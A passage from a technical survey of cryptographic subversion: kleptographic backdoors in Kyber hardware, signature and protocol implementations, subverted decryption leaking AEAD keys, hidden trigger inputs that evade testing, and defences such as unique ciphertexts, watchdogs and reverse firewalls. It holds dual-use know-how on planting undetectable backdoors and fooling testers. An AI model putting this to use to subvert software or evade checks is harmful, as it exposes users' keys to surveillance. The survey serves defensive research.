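Unmodified software verifies the signatures, and Idrassi tested the channel in an existing code library for all three parameter sets. However, whoever reads the hidden data must already have part of the signer's secret key. The longer messages in Simmons's ElGamal channel come with a similar condition. The ML-DSA channel is therefore useful to a subverter who already has that part of the key and wants to leak other secrets, but not to one who is still trying to steal the key. Idrassi does not present the technique as new and credits the underlying observation to Galteland and Gjøsteen.

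In *Hardware Implementation of Stealthy and Lightweight Backdoor for CRYSTALS-Kyber*, Mandal, Ravi and colleagues (2025) built a kleptographic backdoor into a chip design that generates keys for Kyber, the algorithm behind ML-KEM, the standard that two parties use to agree on a shared key. The attack requires control over the supplier, and they note that companies often buy such components from third parties. The backdoor took up 2% of the design's area. Kyber decryption fails very occasionally even without a backdoor, and the modified version's failure rate was indistinguishable from the original's. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the modified design would easily pass tests of performance and function. That is a weaker guarantee than undetectability, but it probably covers the tests a buyer would run.

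### Whole protocols

Encryption and signatures usually run inside a larger protocol, which gives a subverter more places to hide data. In *ASAP*, Berndt, Wichelmann and colleagues (2022) studied three widely used protocols: TLS, WireGuard (for private networks) and Signal (for instant messaging).

They found that two properties designers work hard to achieve also make a protocol open to ASAs. Forward secrecy keeps old conversations safe if someone later steals a long-term key, and post-compromise security lets a conversation become safe again after a theft. Both require the parties to keep replacing their keys, which takes fresh randomness, and an ASA needs that randomness too. A designer who removed it to keep out subverters would have to give up both protections against key theft.

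In TLS and WireGuard, carefully placed ASAs leaked long-term secrets within a few messages and were unlikely to be detected. This is worse than losing one session's key, because the subverter can use a long-term secret to impersonate its owner in later sessions. The leak took many more messages in Signal, because its "double ratchet" keeps changing the keys as a conversation goes on.

That advantage lasts only until the leak is complete. In a preprint of the same study, Berndt, Wichelmann and colleagues (2020) reported that once Signal's long-term key had leaked, their attack completely subverted the messenger's security. They blamed how Signal had implemented support for several devices on one account, so this finding concerns the app at that time and may not apply to the ratchet itself.

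Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) later refined the model in *Subverting Cryptographic Protocols from A Fine-Grained Perspective*, arguing for definitions specific to protocols. Their case study is two-party ECDSA, in which two parties who each hold a share of a signing key produce a signature together.

### Receivers as targets

All the attacks described so far subvert a program that sends something random. *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, by Armour and Poettering, shows that a subverted decryption program can also leak the key, which it shares with the sender in symmetric encryption. Decryption is deterministic and its result stays on the user's machine, but an eavesdropper can often see whether the receiver accepted a message, for example because the sender's machine automatically resends rejected messages.

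AEAD (authenticated encryption with associated data) is the most widely used form of symmetric encryption. Each ciphertext includes extra bits that let the receiver recognise and reject altered data. Armour and Poettering designed two attacks on the receiver.

In the passive attack, the subverter only listens. As in the stateless attack on encryption, a pseudorandom function maps each ciphertext to a position in the key and a bit. If the bit matches the key at that position, the program rejects the valid ciphertext with a small probability δ. The subverter learns one bit of the key from each wrongful rejection. With δ = 0.1, the subverter should need to watch about 13,910 ciphertexts to collect a 128-bit key. Armour and Poettering ran the attack 10,000 times against AES-GCM, a common AEAD scheme, and needed an average of 13,921 ciphertexts.

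A tester can catch this attack quite easily. At δ = 0.1 the program rejects about one valid ciphertext in 20, so a tester who tries 100 has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one rejected. A smaller δ makes each test less likely to expose the attack, but the subverter still needs about 695 wrongful rejections in total to learn the key. On an unreliable network, users might blame these rejections on a bad connection.

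In the active attack, the subverter also interferes with the traffic, replacing a genuine ciphertext with a version scrambled using the subversion key. An honest receiver would reject this version, but the subverted receiver unscrambles it, finds a valid ciphertext, and accepts or rejects it according to one bit of the user's key. If it accepts, the user gets the sender's original message and has no reason for suspicion.

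The subverter needed to see 695 ciphertexts on average in the simulations, and has to replace only 128 of them, one for each key bit. Detection is now very hard, because the program treats every genuine ciphertext correctly. A tester who tries q ciphertexts has an advantage of at most

q/2^τ + (advantage against the scrambling function),

where τ is the number of extra bits in each ciphertext. With 128 extra bits and a billion tests, the first term is about 2^-98. Armour and Poettering suggest that an agency could store everyone's traffic and use the active attack only on people who later attract its interest. The recovered key would then open the stored messages too.

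These attacks show that the resistance to subversion found in earlier work covers only the sender. Several papers, including the one that introduced ASAs, had concluded that AEAD schemes such as GCM, CCM and OCB resist subversion if the sender and receiver take their nonces, the values that must differ for each message, from a shared counter. Those papers gave the tester access only to the sender's program, so in their models any subversion of the receiver was undetectable by default.

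A longer key does not necessarily help either. Leaking a 256-bit key would take more than twice as many ciphertexts as leaking a 128-bit key. But GCM and OCB3, a version of OCB, each rely on a secret internal value that is 128 bits long whatever the key length. Armour and Poettering show that a subverter who learns this value can read messages without the key, if they can get altered ciphertexts decrypted.

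Message authentication has the same weakness. It uses a shared key to compute a tag that shows who sent a message, without hiding the content. In a companion paper, Armour and Poettering leak that key through the program that checks the tags. They consider this especially dangerous because software updates may depend on such tags. A subverter who can forge them could send out an update that also replaces the encryption software. In a later paper, they extended the attack to public-key encryption and gave a single framework for any scheme in which the receiver holds a secret key.

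Checking a tag and decrypting a ciphertext are both deterministic, but neither attack contradicts the theorem of Berndt and Liśkiewicz. The passive attack is consistent with it because a tester can detect the attack. The theorem doesn't cover the active attack, because it applies to programs that leak on whatever inputs they receive, and this one leaks only when triggered by a scrambled ciphertext that only someone with the subversion key can make.

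## Removing randomness, and the hidden trigger that remains

Subverted programs can leak information through the choices that a specification leaves open, so one defence is a specification that leaves none. Bellare and colleagues proved in 2014 that this works for a certain class of symmetric encryption schemes. In these schemes, a subverted program cannot leak anything through its ciphertexts if they always decrypt correctly. Within a year, other researchers had found an attack that avoids this condition by producing ciphertexts that do not always decrypt correctly.

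### One acceptable ciphertext

The usual security properties of encryption do not hold against a program that has the key, so Bellare and colleagues turned to a simpler property, which is how many different ciphertexts the honest decryption program will accept for one message.

A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for every key K, message M, receiver's current state τ and associated data A, at most one ciphertext decrypts to M. Associated data is unencrypted information, such as a network address, that travels with the message.

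A scheme with unique ciphertexts must be deterministic, because if an honest sender could produce two ciphertexts for the same message in the same state, the receiver would have to accept both. But Carnemolla and Di Raimondo show that a deterministic scheme need not have unique ciphertexts. In their example, a deterministic cipher adds a fixed number of zeros to the end of every ciphertext, and the decryption program removes them without checking them. The scheme is still deterministic, but a subverted program can replace the zeros with anything, including the user's key encrypted under the subversion key, and the message still decrypts correctly.

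With unique ciphertexts there is no such room. Suppose a subverted program meets the decryptability condition, and follow a conversation from its first message:

1. The honest program would have sent a ciphertext C, which decrypts to M.
2. The subverted program sends C′, which also decrypts to M, by the decryptability condition.
3. Only one ciphertext decrypts to M at this point, so C′ = C.
4. The receiver has processed the same ciphertext either way and is in the same state, so the argument applies again to the next message.

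The subverted program therefore sends exactly what the honest one would. In the surveillance game, the subverter sees the same traffic whichever way the coin falls, so it guesses the coin correctly half the time and its surveillance advantage is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0. Most results in this field show only that an advantage is negligible, but here it is exactly zero, even if the subverter has the subversion key and unlimited computing power.

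Bellare and colleagues also built a scheme with this property. Both sides keep a counter σ, and the key has two halves, K₁ and K₂. The sender transmits the pair (W, T), where

W = P(K₁, σ ‖ M) and T = F(K₂, W ‖ A).

P is a keyed permutation, which scrambles strings so that no two inputs give the same output, and F computes an authentication tag. The receiver runs P backwards, recomputes the tag, and checks that the counter σ matches their own. Only one W unscrambles to σ ‖ M, and only one T is the correct tag for that W, so only one pair (W, T) passes.

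The argument holds even if P and F are insecure. For example, a permutation that left every message readable would still give unique ciphertexts. A designer therefore has to establish secrecy and resistance to subversion separately.

### Using the nonce as a counter

The example scheme may be slow, since the likely candidates for P have to process each message twice. Bellare and colleagues therefore showed how to convert existing nonce-based schemes such as GCM, in which the encryption program takes the nonce as an input and makes no random choices. If the calling software picks nonces at random, a subverter can exploit that choice, so the conversion uses a counter as the nonce instead. The receiver takes the nonce from their own counter, which means the sender cannot choose it.

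The original scheme must also be "tidy", meaning that if a ciphertext decrypts to M under some nonce, encrypting M under that nonce gives back the same ciphertext. Two ciphertexts that decrypt to M under the same nonce must then be identical, because both equal the encryption of M. The scheme with the unchecked tail is not tidy, because encrypting the message again restores the zeros. Most practical nonce-based schemes are tidy, and the conversion keeps their speed.

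The drawback is that both the sender and the receiver have to keep state. Without a counter, the receiver would have to accept a message under any counter value, and a subverted program could leak data through the value it picked.

The sender's and receiver's counters can get out of sync. In the example scheme, the receiver rejects any ciphertext with the wrong number and does not advance their counter, so after one lost message they will reject every later one until the two sides resynchronise. A sender whose machine is restored from an old backup will reuse counter values, and two machines that share a key cannot both send unless they divide the values between them.

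Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, considered this requirement prohibitive. They wrote that only stateless encryption was workable on current networks, and that all deployed schemes were stateless. That seems too sweeping for the reliable, in-order connections that Bellare and colleagues had in mind.

### Unique signatures

Signatures avoid the problem of state. A signature does not have to hide the message, so the same message can safely get the same signature every time, and the signer needs no counter. Ateniese and colleagues proved a result for signatures that closely matches the one for encryption.

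A signature scheme is unique if each message has only one valid signature under an honestly generated public key. Their example is the RSA full-domain hash. The public key is a pair of numbers, N and e. A hash function H, which anyone can compute, turns the message M into a number below N. The signer uses their secret key to find the number s for which

s^e mod N = H(M).

Raising to the power e only rearranges the numbers below N, so exactly one s passes the check.

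The counterpart of decryptability is verifiability, which requires the subverted program's signatures to pass the ordinary check. Ateniese and colleagues also allow for a more persistent attacker, who can replace the signing program again and again, choosing each version in the light of the public key and everything seen so far. If the attacker uses n subverted programs and gets q signatures from each, their advantage in telling these from honest signatures is at most

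qn × (ν_c + ν_v + ν_u).

Here ν_c is the chance that an honest signature fails the check, ν_v is the chance that a subverted one fails, and ν_u is the chance that two different signatures on a message are both valid. If all three are zero, the advantage is also zero.

Even one random bit per signature is enough to leak a signing key. The Katz–Wang signature scheme uses a single random bit, which anyone can recover from the signature. Ateniese and colleagues describe a subverter who gives the program a random string as long as the signing key. In each signature, the program replaces the random bit with the next key bit, flipped if the next bit of the string is 1. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a tester without the string has exactly zero advantage in detecting the change. The subverter uses the string to recover one key bit from each signature.

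Making a signature scheme deterministic is not always enough either. Some deterministic schemes compute their "random" bits from secret information. Someone checking the signature cannot repeat that calculation, so a signature made with other bits also passes. Only a tester who holds the signing key can catch the substitution.

### A program that waits

Both theorems assume that the subverted program's output passes the ordinary check. *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering, 2015) criticised the requirement of perfect decryptability as too strict, but also showed that no encryption scheme can meet the definition if it tolerates even tiny failure rates.

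They proved this with an attack that works on any scheme, including those with unique ciphertexts. In its simplest form, the subversion key S is a random string of 128 bits. The program encrypts every message honestly unless the message is S. In that case it computes the honest ciphertext C and outputs

C ‖ K,

which is the ciphertext with the user's key attached. S is the trigger. The subverter arranges for the user's machine to encrypt S, intercepts the result, and reads the key. The surveillance advantage is almost 1. A tester who tries q messages has at most a q/2^128 chance of hitting S.

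The altered ciphertext will not decrypt normally, but the recipient may never see it. A subverter who can intercept the message can remove the key and forward the rest. In a closed system where one vendor supplies the software at both ends, a subverted decryption program could ignore the extra bits.

The subverter is less certain to get the trigger into the victim's machine. Bellare, Jaeger and Kane's 2015 model assumes that users choose their own messages, in which case the attack achieves nothing. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo grant that the ability to choose a victim's messages looks like a great deal of power, but they point to many real attacks in which the adversary had it. The trigger can also depend on associated data such as a network address, which an outsider may find easier to influence than the message. The attacker behind the xz backdoor would have supplied the trigger directly,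 in a login certificate.

Tests on ordinary inputs do not find a trigger because the subverted program behaves correctly on those inputs. The biased-ciphertext attack, by contrast, leaves a pattern in all the traffic, which someone with unlimited computing power could find by trying every subversion key. A triggered program leaves no pattern until someone uses the trigger. A tester who compares it with a trusted copy will see the two agree on every message except S, and each agreement rules out only one of 2^128 possible triggers. Testing on recorded traffic is no better unless the subverter has already used the trigger. If the trigger also depends on the user's identity or location, a laboratory test might not set it off even with the right message. Reading the code might reveal the comparison with S, but in this model the subverter has obfuscated it.

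Triggers also threaten signatures, since a program could output the signing key when asked to sign one secret message. The theorem of Ateniese and colleagues excludes this because it requires the failure rate ν_v to be small for each message separately. A program may occasionally fail at random, but it cannot reliably fail on any particular message. If the failure rate only has to be small on average over all messages, a program with a trigger can meet the condition, and an attacker who knows the trigger can steal the key.

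Ateniese and colleagues showed that, under the weaker condition, unique signatures still resist forgery by an attacker who sees signatures only on randomly chosen messages. This is enough for a simple identification protocol, in which a device proves its identity by signing a random challenge, because a random challenge will practically never be the trigger. The guarantee covers only attackers who watch honest exchanges, since someone posing as the other party could send the trigger as the challenge.

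### Catching the leak instead of the program

Degabriele and colleagues concluded that no one-time test can settle whether a program is subverted, and that users should try to catch it in the act of leaking. Their revised definition drops the decryptability condition and adds a detector to the surveillance game:

1. The referee tosses a coin to choose between the honest and the subverted program, as before.
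2. The subverter, who knows S but not the user's key, chooses messages and sees the ciphertexts.
3. The detector gets the user's key and a full record of the messages, associated data and ciphertexts, and also guesses how the coin fell.

A scheme is secure if a single detector does at least as well as the subverter against every possible subversion:

detection advantage ≥ surveillance advantage.

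Schemes with unique ciphertexts also meet this definition. The detector decrypts each recorded ciphertext and compares the result with the original message. If they all match, every ciphertext is the one the honest program would have sent, so the subverter has learned nothing from them. If the subverted program sends even one different ciphertext, the detector finds a mismatch. When this happens with probability p over a session, the detector's advantage is p and the subverter's is at most p.

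Degabriele and colleagues consider this guarantee stronger than the one in the original 2014 definition, which ensured only that any useful subversion had some chance, however small, of causing a decryption error.

However, the revised definition gives up a good deal of protection. The detector examines the record only afterwards, and in the trigger attack a single ciphertext contains the whole key, so the key can leak before the attack is detected. Checking each ciphertext before it leaves the machine would stop the leak, but this requires a trustworthy checker with access to the user's key alongside an untrusted program. Ateniese and colleagues object that the user's machine may be completely compromised, and that the definition offers no protection against subversions that the detector does catch. If the trigger is never used, a subverted program will go unnoticed indefinitely.

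The dispute changes little for designers of encryption schemes, since both definitions favour unique ciphertexts. It affects users more, because adopting the right scheme was enough under the original definition, but the revised one requires somebody to keep checking the traffic. Both definitions cover only leaks through ciphertexts. Degabriele and colleagues mention timing, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation as other routes, though they think such attacks would be harder because they would have to target particular users. Neither definition covers the receiver's program, which Armour and Poettering attacked.

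### Substitution combined with stolen keys

An agency that can replace a user's encryption program may also be able to steal keys from the machine, for example with spyware. Researchers call this key exfiltration. Colombo and Vizár prove that no encryption scheme can by itself withstand both substitution and exfiltration if the attacker coordinates them, and they describe a realistic attack that does this. Removing randomness is therefore not a complete defence, even for a scheme with unique ciphertexts.

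In a paper presented at the Latincrypt conference in October 2025, Colombo and Vizár bring randomness back by defining a new kind of encryption scheme that receives its random values from an external source. Their construction provably resists substitution and key theft together, provided that the source is verifiable. This is compatible with the advice from 2014, because Bellare and colleagues warned against "unverifiable algorithmic choice", and here the program does not choose the random values. But users now depend on an external source of randomness, which they must be able to check.

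## Watchdogs: testing components before they are trusted

Some algorithms need randomness to be secure. Keys must be unpredictable, and deterministic public-key encryption lets eavesdroppers test guesses about the message. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) proposed keeping the randomness and testing the programs before anyone relies on them.

In the watchdog model, the subverter writes every cryptographic program the user will run, including the key generator, which earlier defences had assumed was not subverted. A trusted tester, called the watchdog, compares the programs with their specification, and the scheme must stay secure with any programs that pass.

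### Accept or reject

The model has three stages:

1. The subverter supplies an implementation of every algorithm in the scheme.
2. The watchdog, who has the specification, runs these programs on inputs of their choice and accepts or rejects them. The watchdog sees only inputs and outputs.
3. The subverter attacks the scheme in an ordinary security game, in which the users run the subverter's programs.

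A scheme resists subversion if there is an efficient watchdog such that, for every efficient subverter, either the watchdog has a non-negligible chance of detecting the subversion or the subverter's advantage in the security game is negligible. The same watchdog must work against all subverters because users cannot know in advance which one they face. The chance of detection is the difference between the rates at which the watchdog rejects subverted and honest programs, so a watchdog that rejects everything has a detection chance of zero.

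An offline watchdog tests the programs once, before use. An online watchdog also reads the public messages that the programs send afterwards, and an omniscient one sees the users' keys as well. The defences that remove randomness need the more powerful kinds. Checking that every ciphertext decrypts correctly requires the decryption key, so only an omniscient watchdog can enforce the condition that Bellare and colleagues imposed in 2014. An online watchdog is enough for unique signatures, because anyone can check a signature. Chow, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite*, point out that even an online watchdog is hard to set up in practice, since it has to collect all the traffic. Most later work therefore tries to use only an offline watchdog.

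### What a test can rule out

Suppose that a deterministic program gives the wrong answer on a share ε of its inputs. One random test misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − ε)^n.

If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, 1,000 tests miss the fault with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. But if it is wrong only on trigger inputs, which make up one in 2^40, a million tests find the fault with probability 10^6/2^40, or about one in a million.

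A watchdog needs roughly 4.6/ε tests to have a 99% chance of finding a fault. For the trigger that fires on one input in 2^40, that is 5 trillion tests, which would take 59 days at a million tests per second. For a single 128-bit trigger, testing at the same rate would take about 5 × 10^25 years.

Testing still protects users well when the program's inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and hardly at all when an attacker can choose them. If the trigger is one input in 2^40, a user who later runs the program on a million random inputs also has only about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can supply it on purpose. Russell, Tang and colleagues therefore concluded in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary* (2017) that a subverted program should never receive a "naked" input from the adversary.

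### Why randomised programs pass

A randomised program has no single correct output for the watchdog to check against. Using the trick behind the biased-ciphertext attack, a subverted generator can output only strings whose secret label is 0. Nobody without the subversion key can detect this. Berndt and Liśkiewicz showed how widely the trick applies. Testing cannot certify a randomised program as long as users treat it as a single black box.

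Russell and colleagues therefore proposed a split-program model, in which the specification divides each randomised algorithm into a generator, which produces random bits, and a deterministic part, which turns those bits and any other inputs into the output. The subverter must supply the pieces separately, and the watchdog tests each one. A small piece of trusted code then runs them and passes the output of one to the next, a step called trusted amalgamation.

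The deterministic part is now easy to test. The watchdog can draw random bits from the generator that supplies it, run the subverted part and the specification on those bits, and compare the answers. The generator is harder to test, but the watchdog can at least check it for repeated outputs, because a predictable generator repeats itself. If the subverter can guess the next output with probability ε, two outputs will match with probability at least ε². For example, a generator that gives one particular string once in 1,000 times has a 96% chance of repeating it within 5,000 outputs, whereas an honest 128-bit generator almost never repeats an output.

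This test does not catch a generator whose outputs are unpredictable but biased. Passing the outputs through a hash function does not help, even if the hash function is untampered. Russell and colleagues demonstrate this with an attack on public-key encryption of a single bit. The subverted generator contains unmodified copies of the hash function and the encryption algorithm, and has access to the public key. It draws a random string, computes the ciphertexts that string would produce for the messages 0 and 1, and keeps the string only if the secret labels of the two ciphertexts are 0 and 1 respectively. This takes four tries on average. The subverter can then read the message from the label of any ciphertext. With 128-bit strings, a watchdog who examines a billion of them has an advantage of only about 2^-64 in detecting the subversion, plus the negligible chance of breaking the pseudorandom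 function.

### Two generators instead of one

The attack works because the generator can calculate the effect of each candidate before choosing one. Russell and colleagues prevent this by splitting the generator in two. The generators run in isolation and produce strings r₀ and r₁, and a hash function Φ combines them:

r = Φ(r₀ ‖ r₁).

Neither generator can predict r, because each has only half of the input to Φ. Trying many values of r₀ doesn't help without r₁. This holds even if the two generators are copies of the same subverted program with the same subversion key.

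The proof treats the specification of Φ as a random oracle, so r looks completely random to anyone who has not already evaluated Φ at r₀ ‖ r₁. The subverter might have done so while writing the programs, or one of the generators might do so while running. Either would have to guess a string that an isolated generator has yet to produce, and the test for repeated outputs shows that such guesses almost always fail. The subverter also supplies the implementation of Φ, so the watchdog checks it against the specification on pairs of strings from the two generators, the same kind of input it will receive in use.

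### Encrypting with untrusted parts

Russell and colleagues used this method to build encryption from programs that the subverter has written. To encrypt a single bit, a user needs a key K and random bits r, each produced by a pair of generators and a hash function. The deterministic part of the encryption program takes K, r and the bit. The watchdog can sample K and r and try both values of the bit, so its tests cover every kind of input the program will receive.

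Longer messages bring back the input-trigger attack, because an attacker may be able to choose the message. One solution is to encrypt each bit separately. This is safe if the program keeps no record of earlier bits, but it is slow. The more efficient solution disguises the message with the exclusive-or operation (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. To encrypt a message m, the trusted code does the following:

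1. It obtains a random string u, as long as the message, from another pair of generators and a hash function.
2. It computes m ⊕ u. For example, if m is 1011 and u is 0110, the result is 1101.
3. It has the subverted program encrypt m ⊕ u, which gives a ciphertext c.
4. It sends both u and c.

The recipient decrypts c to get m ⊕ u, then applies u again to recover m. An eavesdropper can read u but learns nothing from it, since c still hides m ⊕ u. The string u keeps the message hidden from the encryption program. Whatever message an attacker chooses, the program receives a random string, which matches a 128-bit trigger with probability 2^-128. Including u makes the ciphertext longer by the length of the message.

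The XOR step also protects the recipient from censorship. Russell and colleagues imagine a decryption program that works properly except on one message its maker dislikes, such as "your cryptosystem is subverted". With the XOR step, that program would get only a random string and could not recognise the message.

This was the first public-key encryption scheme that needed no trusted randomness to hide messages from a subverter who had written all the cryptographic programs. The guarantee holds even if the subverter chooses the messages that users encrypt. It does not cover a subverter who sends the recipient specially made ciphertexts, which could contain a trigger for the decryption program.

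### Making the tests affordable

The 2015 definition does not specify how long the watchdog must run. It counts any non-negligible chance of detection as a success, and that chance can be as low as one in a million. At that rate, the watchdog would have to repeat its tests several million times to make detection nearly certain. Bemmann, Chen and Jager, in *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs* (2021), object that the watchdog might have to run for longer than the attacker. Their scheme needs only a fixed and fairly small number of tests.

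Their scheme uses a key encapsulation mechanism, which takes a recipient's public key and produces a fresh random key and a ciphertext that lets the recipient recover that key. The user runs n copies, each with its own public key, and combines the n fresh keys with XOR. The subverter doesn't know the combined key if at least one of the n keys is unknown to it.

Suppose the subverted mechanism departs from its specification for a share p of the possible random inputs. The subverter succeeds only if the mechanism passes all W of the watchdog's tests and then goes wrong in all n copies, which happens with probability

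(1 − p)^W × p^n.

The subverter needs p to be small enough to pass the tests but large enough to affect every copy, and the best choice is p = n/(W + n). With 8 copies and 262,144 tests, this p is about one input in 33,000, and the subverter's chance of success is still below 2^-128. The table shows how many tests are needed for this level of security.

| Copies of the mechanism | Tests by the watchdog |
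|---|---|
| 32 | 256 |
| 16 | 2,048 |
| 8 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 8.6 billion |

According to Bemmann and colleagues, a laptop could finish even the 8.6 billion tests within minutes or a few hours for most mechanisms. A little extra testing at the start allows fewer copies, which makes the keys and every later ciphertext smaller. The trusted code encrypts the message by XORing it with the final key, so the message cannot be longer than the key. No subverted program handles the message, so a trigger in it has no effect.

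The random bits come from an even simpler design, based on John von Neumann's method for getting fair results from a biased coin. The trusted code takes two bits from a generator. If they are 0 and then 1, the output is 0. If they are 1 and then 0, the output is 1. If they are equal, the code discards them and tries again. When the generator produces a 1 with probability p, the two useful outcomes each have probability p(1 − p), so the output is fair whatever the bias.

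The watchdog only has to test the rule that combines the bits, which has four possible inputs, and not the generator itself. A biased generator slows the output. A fair one needs four bits on average for each bit of output, and one that produces a 1 a quarter of the time needs between five and six. A generator that always gives 0 would never produce any output, but it would leak nothing.

The method assumes that the generator has no memory. A generator with a counter could compute each bit from the counter and a subversion key. Its output would look random, but the subverter could predict all of it.

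### Checking what a stranger sends

Programs that check signatures or decrypt messages are harder to protect, because their inputs come from other people. If a subverted verification program returns "valid" for just one secret message, its owner will accept a forgery. Such a trigger can also be built into a signing program, which is why the signature scheme in *Cliptography* needed an online watchdog. Russell and colleagues had found that an offline watchdog could not protect a signing program that was not split into components.

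Chow and colleagues got round this by splitting the program further. Their simpler scheme works with any existing signature algorithm but relies on a trusted verification program. To keep the message m away from the signing program, the scheme gives that program two random-looking strings to sign, u and m ⊕ u. Signing these strings alone would make forgery easy, because an attacker who had collected signatures on two random strings, u₁ and u₂, could present them as a signature on the message u₁ ⊕ u₂. The scheme therefore marks each string to show which half of the pair it is, and adds a single-use random tag that ties the halves together.

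The other scheme lets the subverter write the verification program as well. It builds on the RSA full-domain hash, in which a signature s is valid if s^e mod N equals the hash of the message. A program that did the whole check would return a single bit, which a subverter could easily fix in advance. The scheme therefore splits the check, so that the subverted component only calculates s^e mod N and trusted code compares the result with the hash. To pass off a forgery, the component would have to output the exact hash of the forged message.

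The scheme makes that value unpredictable by adding public randomness to the hash after the subverter has delivered the programs. A subverter could still try to hide the hash value in the forged signature, so the trusted code also checks the signature's length. The hash function itself may contain triggers, which the scheme removes with a repair method first presented in 2018. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (2024) describes this method.

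Watchdog defences did not cover authenticated encryption, which protects a message against both reading and alteration, until 2023. *Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Encryption without Random Oracles*, by Bemmann, Berndt and colleagues, starts from a weak pseudorandom function, whose outputs need to look random only when its inputs are random. A watchdog can test such a function thoroughly because the function only has to handle random inputs. Messages are harder to handle because they are not random and an attacker may have chosen them.

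They solved this with a construction by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, in which the message selects the inputs but never serves as one. The key contains two random strings for each bit of the message. For a four-bit message these are K₁,₀ and K₁,₁ for the first bit, K₂,₀ and K₂,₁ for the next, and so on. The message 0110 picks out K₁,₀, K₂,₁, K₃,₁ and K₄,₀. With F as the weak pseudorandom function, the result is

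F( F(K₁,₀, K₂,₁), F(K₃,₁, K₄,₀) ).

The subverter had to deliver F before anyone chose these strings, so a message can make a prepared trigger appear among them only by luck. The result can serve as an authentication tag. The receiver recalculates the tag from the message, and trusted code compares it with the one that arrived. The same function also generates the random-looking bits that encrypt the message. For a 128-bit input, the key needs 256 strings, or 4 kilobytes if each is 128 bits long, and each result takes 127 evaluations of F.

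Bemmann and colleagues assume that users' keys and random values have not been subverted. They leave out key generation because two people who share a key must agree on it, and the protocols for doing so give a subverter many other ways to attack.

In *Subversion-Resilient Signatures without Random Oracles* (2023), Bemmann, Berndt and Chen did the same for signatures, allowing for subverted key generation too. They used Leslie Lamport's signature scheme, one of the oldest. The signer prepares two secret random values for each bit of the message, applies a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to each value, and publishes the results. To sign, the signer reveals one of the two values for each bit. The verifier applies the function to the revealed values and compares the results with the published ones.

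A forger would have to find an input that gives one of the published results. The subverter could build a trigger into the function, but would have to fix the trigger's output before the signer's random values exist, so that output would almost certainly match none of the published results. A Lamport key can sign only one message. Bemmann and colleagues extend the scheme to many messages with a classical construction by Naor and Moti Yung, and acknowledge that the result has larger signatures and needs more computation than earlier schemes. A single Lamport signature on 256 bits, with secret values of 256 bits each, takes up 8 kilobytes, compared with 256 bytes for a common size of RSA signature.

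### Does the joining code just move the problem?

All of these schemes rely on code that the subverter has not touched. This code passes keys and random values between the components, and in most of the schemes it performs XOR operations or comparisons. If someone subverted it, it could attach the user's key to the next message. A sceptic might say that the watchdog model only moves the problem from the cryptographic programs to the code that joins them.

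Some such trust is unavoidable. If every operation on an attacker's input takes place inside subverted code, that code can contain a trigger that an offline watchdog will not find. The 2023 work on authenticated encryption makes this argument for its trusted XOR and comparison, and adds that the joining code should be simple enough to check automatically or to build in trusted hardware. An XOR of two long strings is a row of identical one-bit operations, each with four possible inputs, so an engineer can inspect all of it more easily than a whole cryptographic library. Chow and colleagues also point out that basic operations normally come from the computer's own architecture, which the supplier of the cryptography does not control. A subverter would then have to compromise two suppliers, although an intelligence agency might manage that.

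The objection has more force against the assumption of isolation, because something has to stop the two generators from communicating. Russell and colleagues suggest software containers, restrictions on which operating system functions each program can call, separate hardware, or moving one generator to another machine. The software options depend on an operating system that is far harder to inspect than an XOR. Russell and colleagues reply that every earlier defence also had to separate its trusted parts from the subverted ones, usually without saying so. The comparison is fair, but it does not make isolation easier. Users also need to know that they are running the same programs that the watchdog tested, and Russell and colleagues suggest digitally signing the code for this purpose.

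Even perfect joining code does not help against a "time bomb", a program that follows its specification until it has run a certain number of times, or until some later date, and then begins to leak. Hodges and Stebila showed that resetting a program can expose some attacks that rely on memory. But a watchdog that tests for a limited time cannot rule out a later change, so protection against time bombs has to continue while the program is in use.

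## Reverse firewalls: cleaning messages on the way out

A reverse firewall runs while a program is in use, so it can act against a time bomb that testers missed. An ordinary firewall sits between a local network and the internet to keep attackers out. A reverse firewall sits in the same place, perhaps inside a router, but its designers assume that the attacker has already subverted the user's machine. It alters the messages that the machine sends and receives so that the machine cannot leak secrets through them.

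*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) introduced the idea. A year earlier, Bellare and colleagues had recommended removing the program's random choices. A reverse firewall instead adds its own, which override the program's. It resembles the warden in Simmons's story of the two prisoners, but it rewrites messages as well as reading them.

### Three properties

Suppose that Alice wants to communicate with Bob using a protocol, which is a fixed schedule of messages. Her firewall sees the messages that enter and leave her machine, along with the protocol's public values. It does not see her keys or anything else on the machine. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz define three properties that the firewall should have:

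1. It maintains functionality. If Alice's machine is honest, the protocol still does its job with the firewall in place.
2. It preserves security. Whatever the protocol guarantees to Alice when her machine is honest, it still guarantees when a subverted machine runs behind the firewall.
3. It resists exfiltration. A subverted machine cannot leak any information through the firewall.

A game defines the third property precisely. The attacker writes a subverted program for Alice's machine, and may also write programs for the other parties and choose everyone's inputs. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether Alice's machine runs the honest program or the subverted one, then runs the protocol with her machine behind the firewall in either case. The attacker sees the messages outside the firewall and anything stored by the other parties they control, then guesses which program ran. If every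 efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, nobody outside can even tell whether Alice's machine is subverted.

A firewall can preserve security without resisting exfiltration. *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* (Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2016) gives the example of a protocol for agreeing on a secret key that begins with an extra message of arbitrary content. The extra message does not make the key less secret, but a subverted machine can fill it with stolen data.

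### What happens if the firewall is corrupt

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz require the protocol to be secure and functional without a firewall. This protects Alice if her machine is honest and the firewall is corrupt. The firewall holds no secrets, so it can do no more than any other attacker on the line between her and Bob, and the protocol already resists those attackers. A corrupt firewall can block her messages, but so can anyone who controls the network. Dodis and colleagues also require the protocol to resist active attackers, who alter messages, as well as eavesdroppers.

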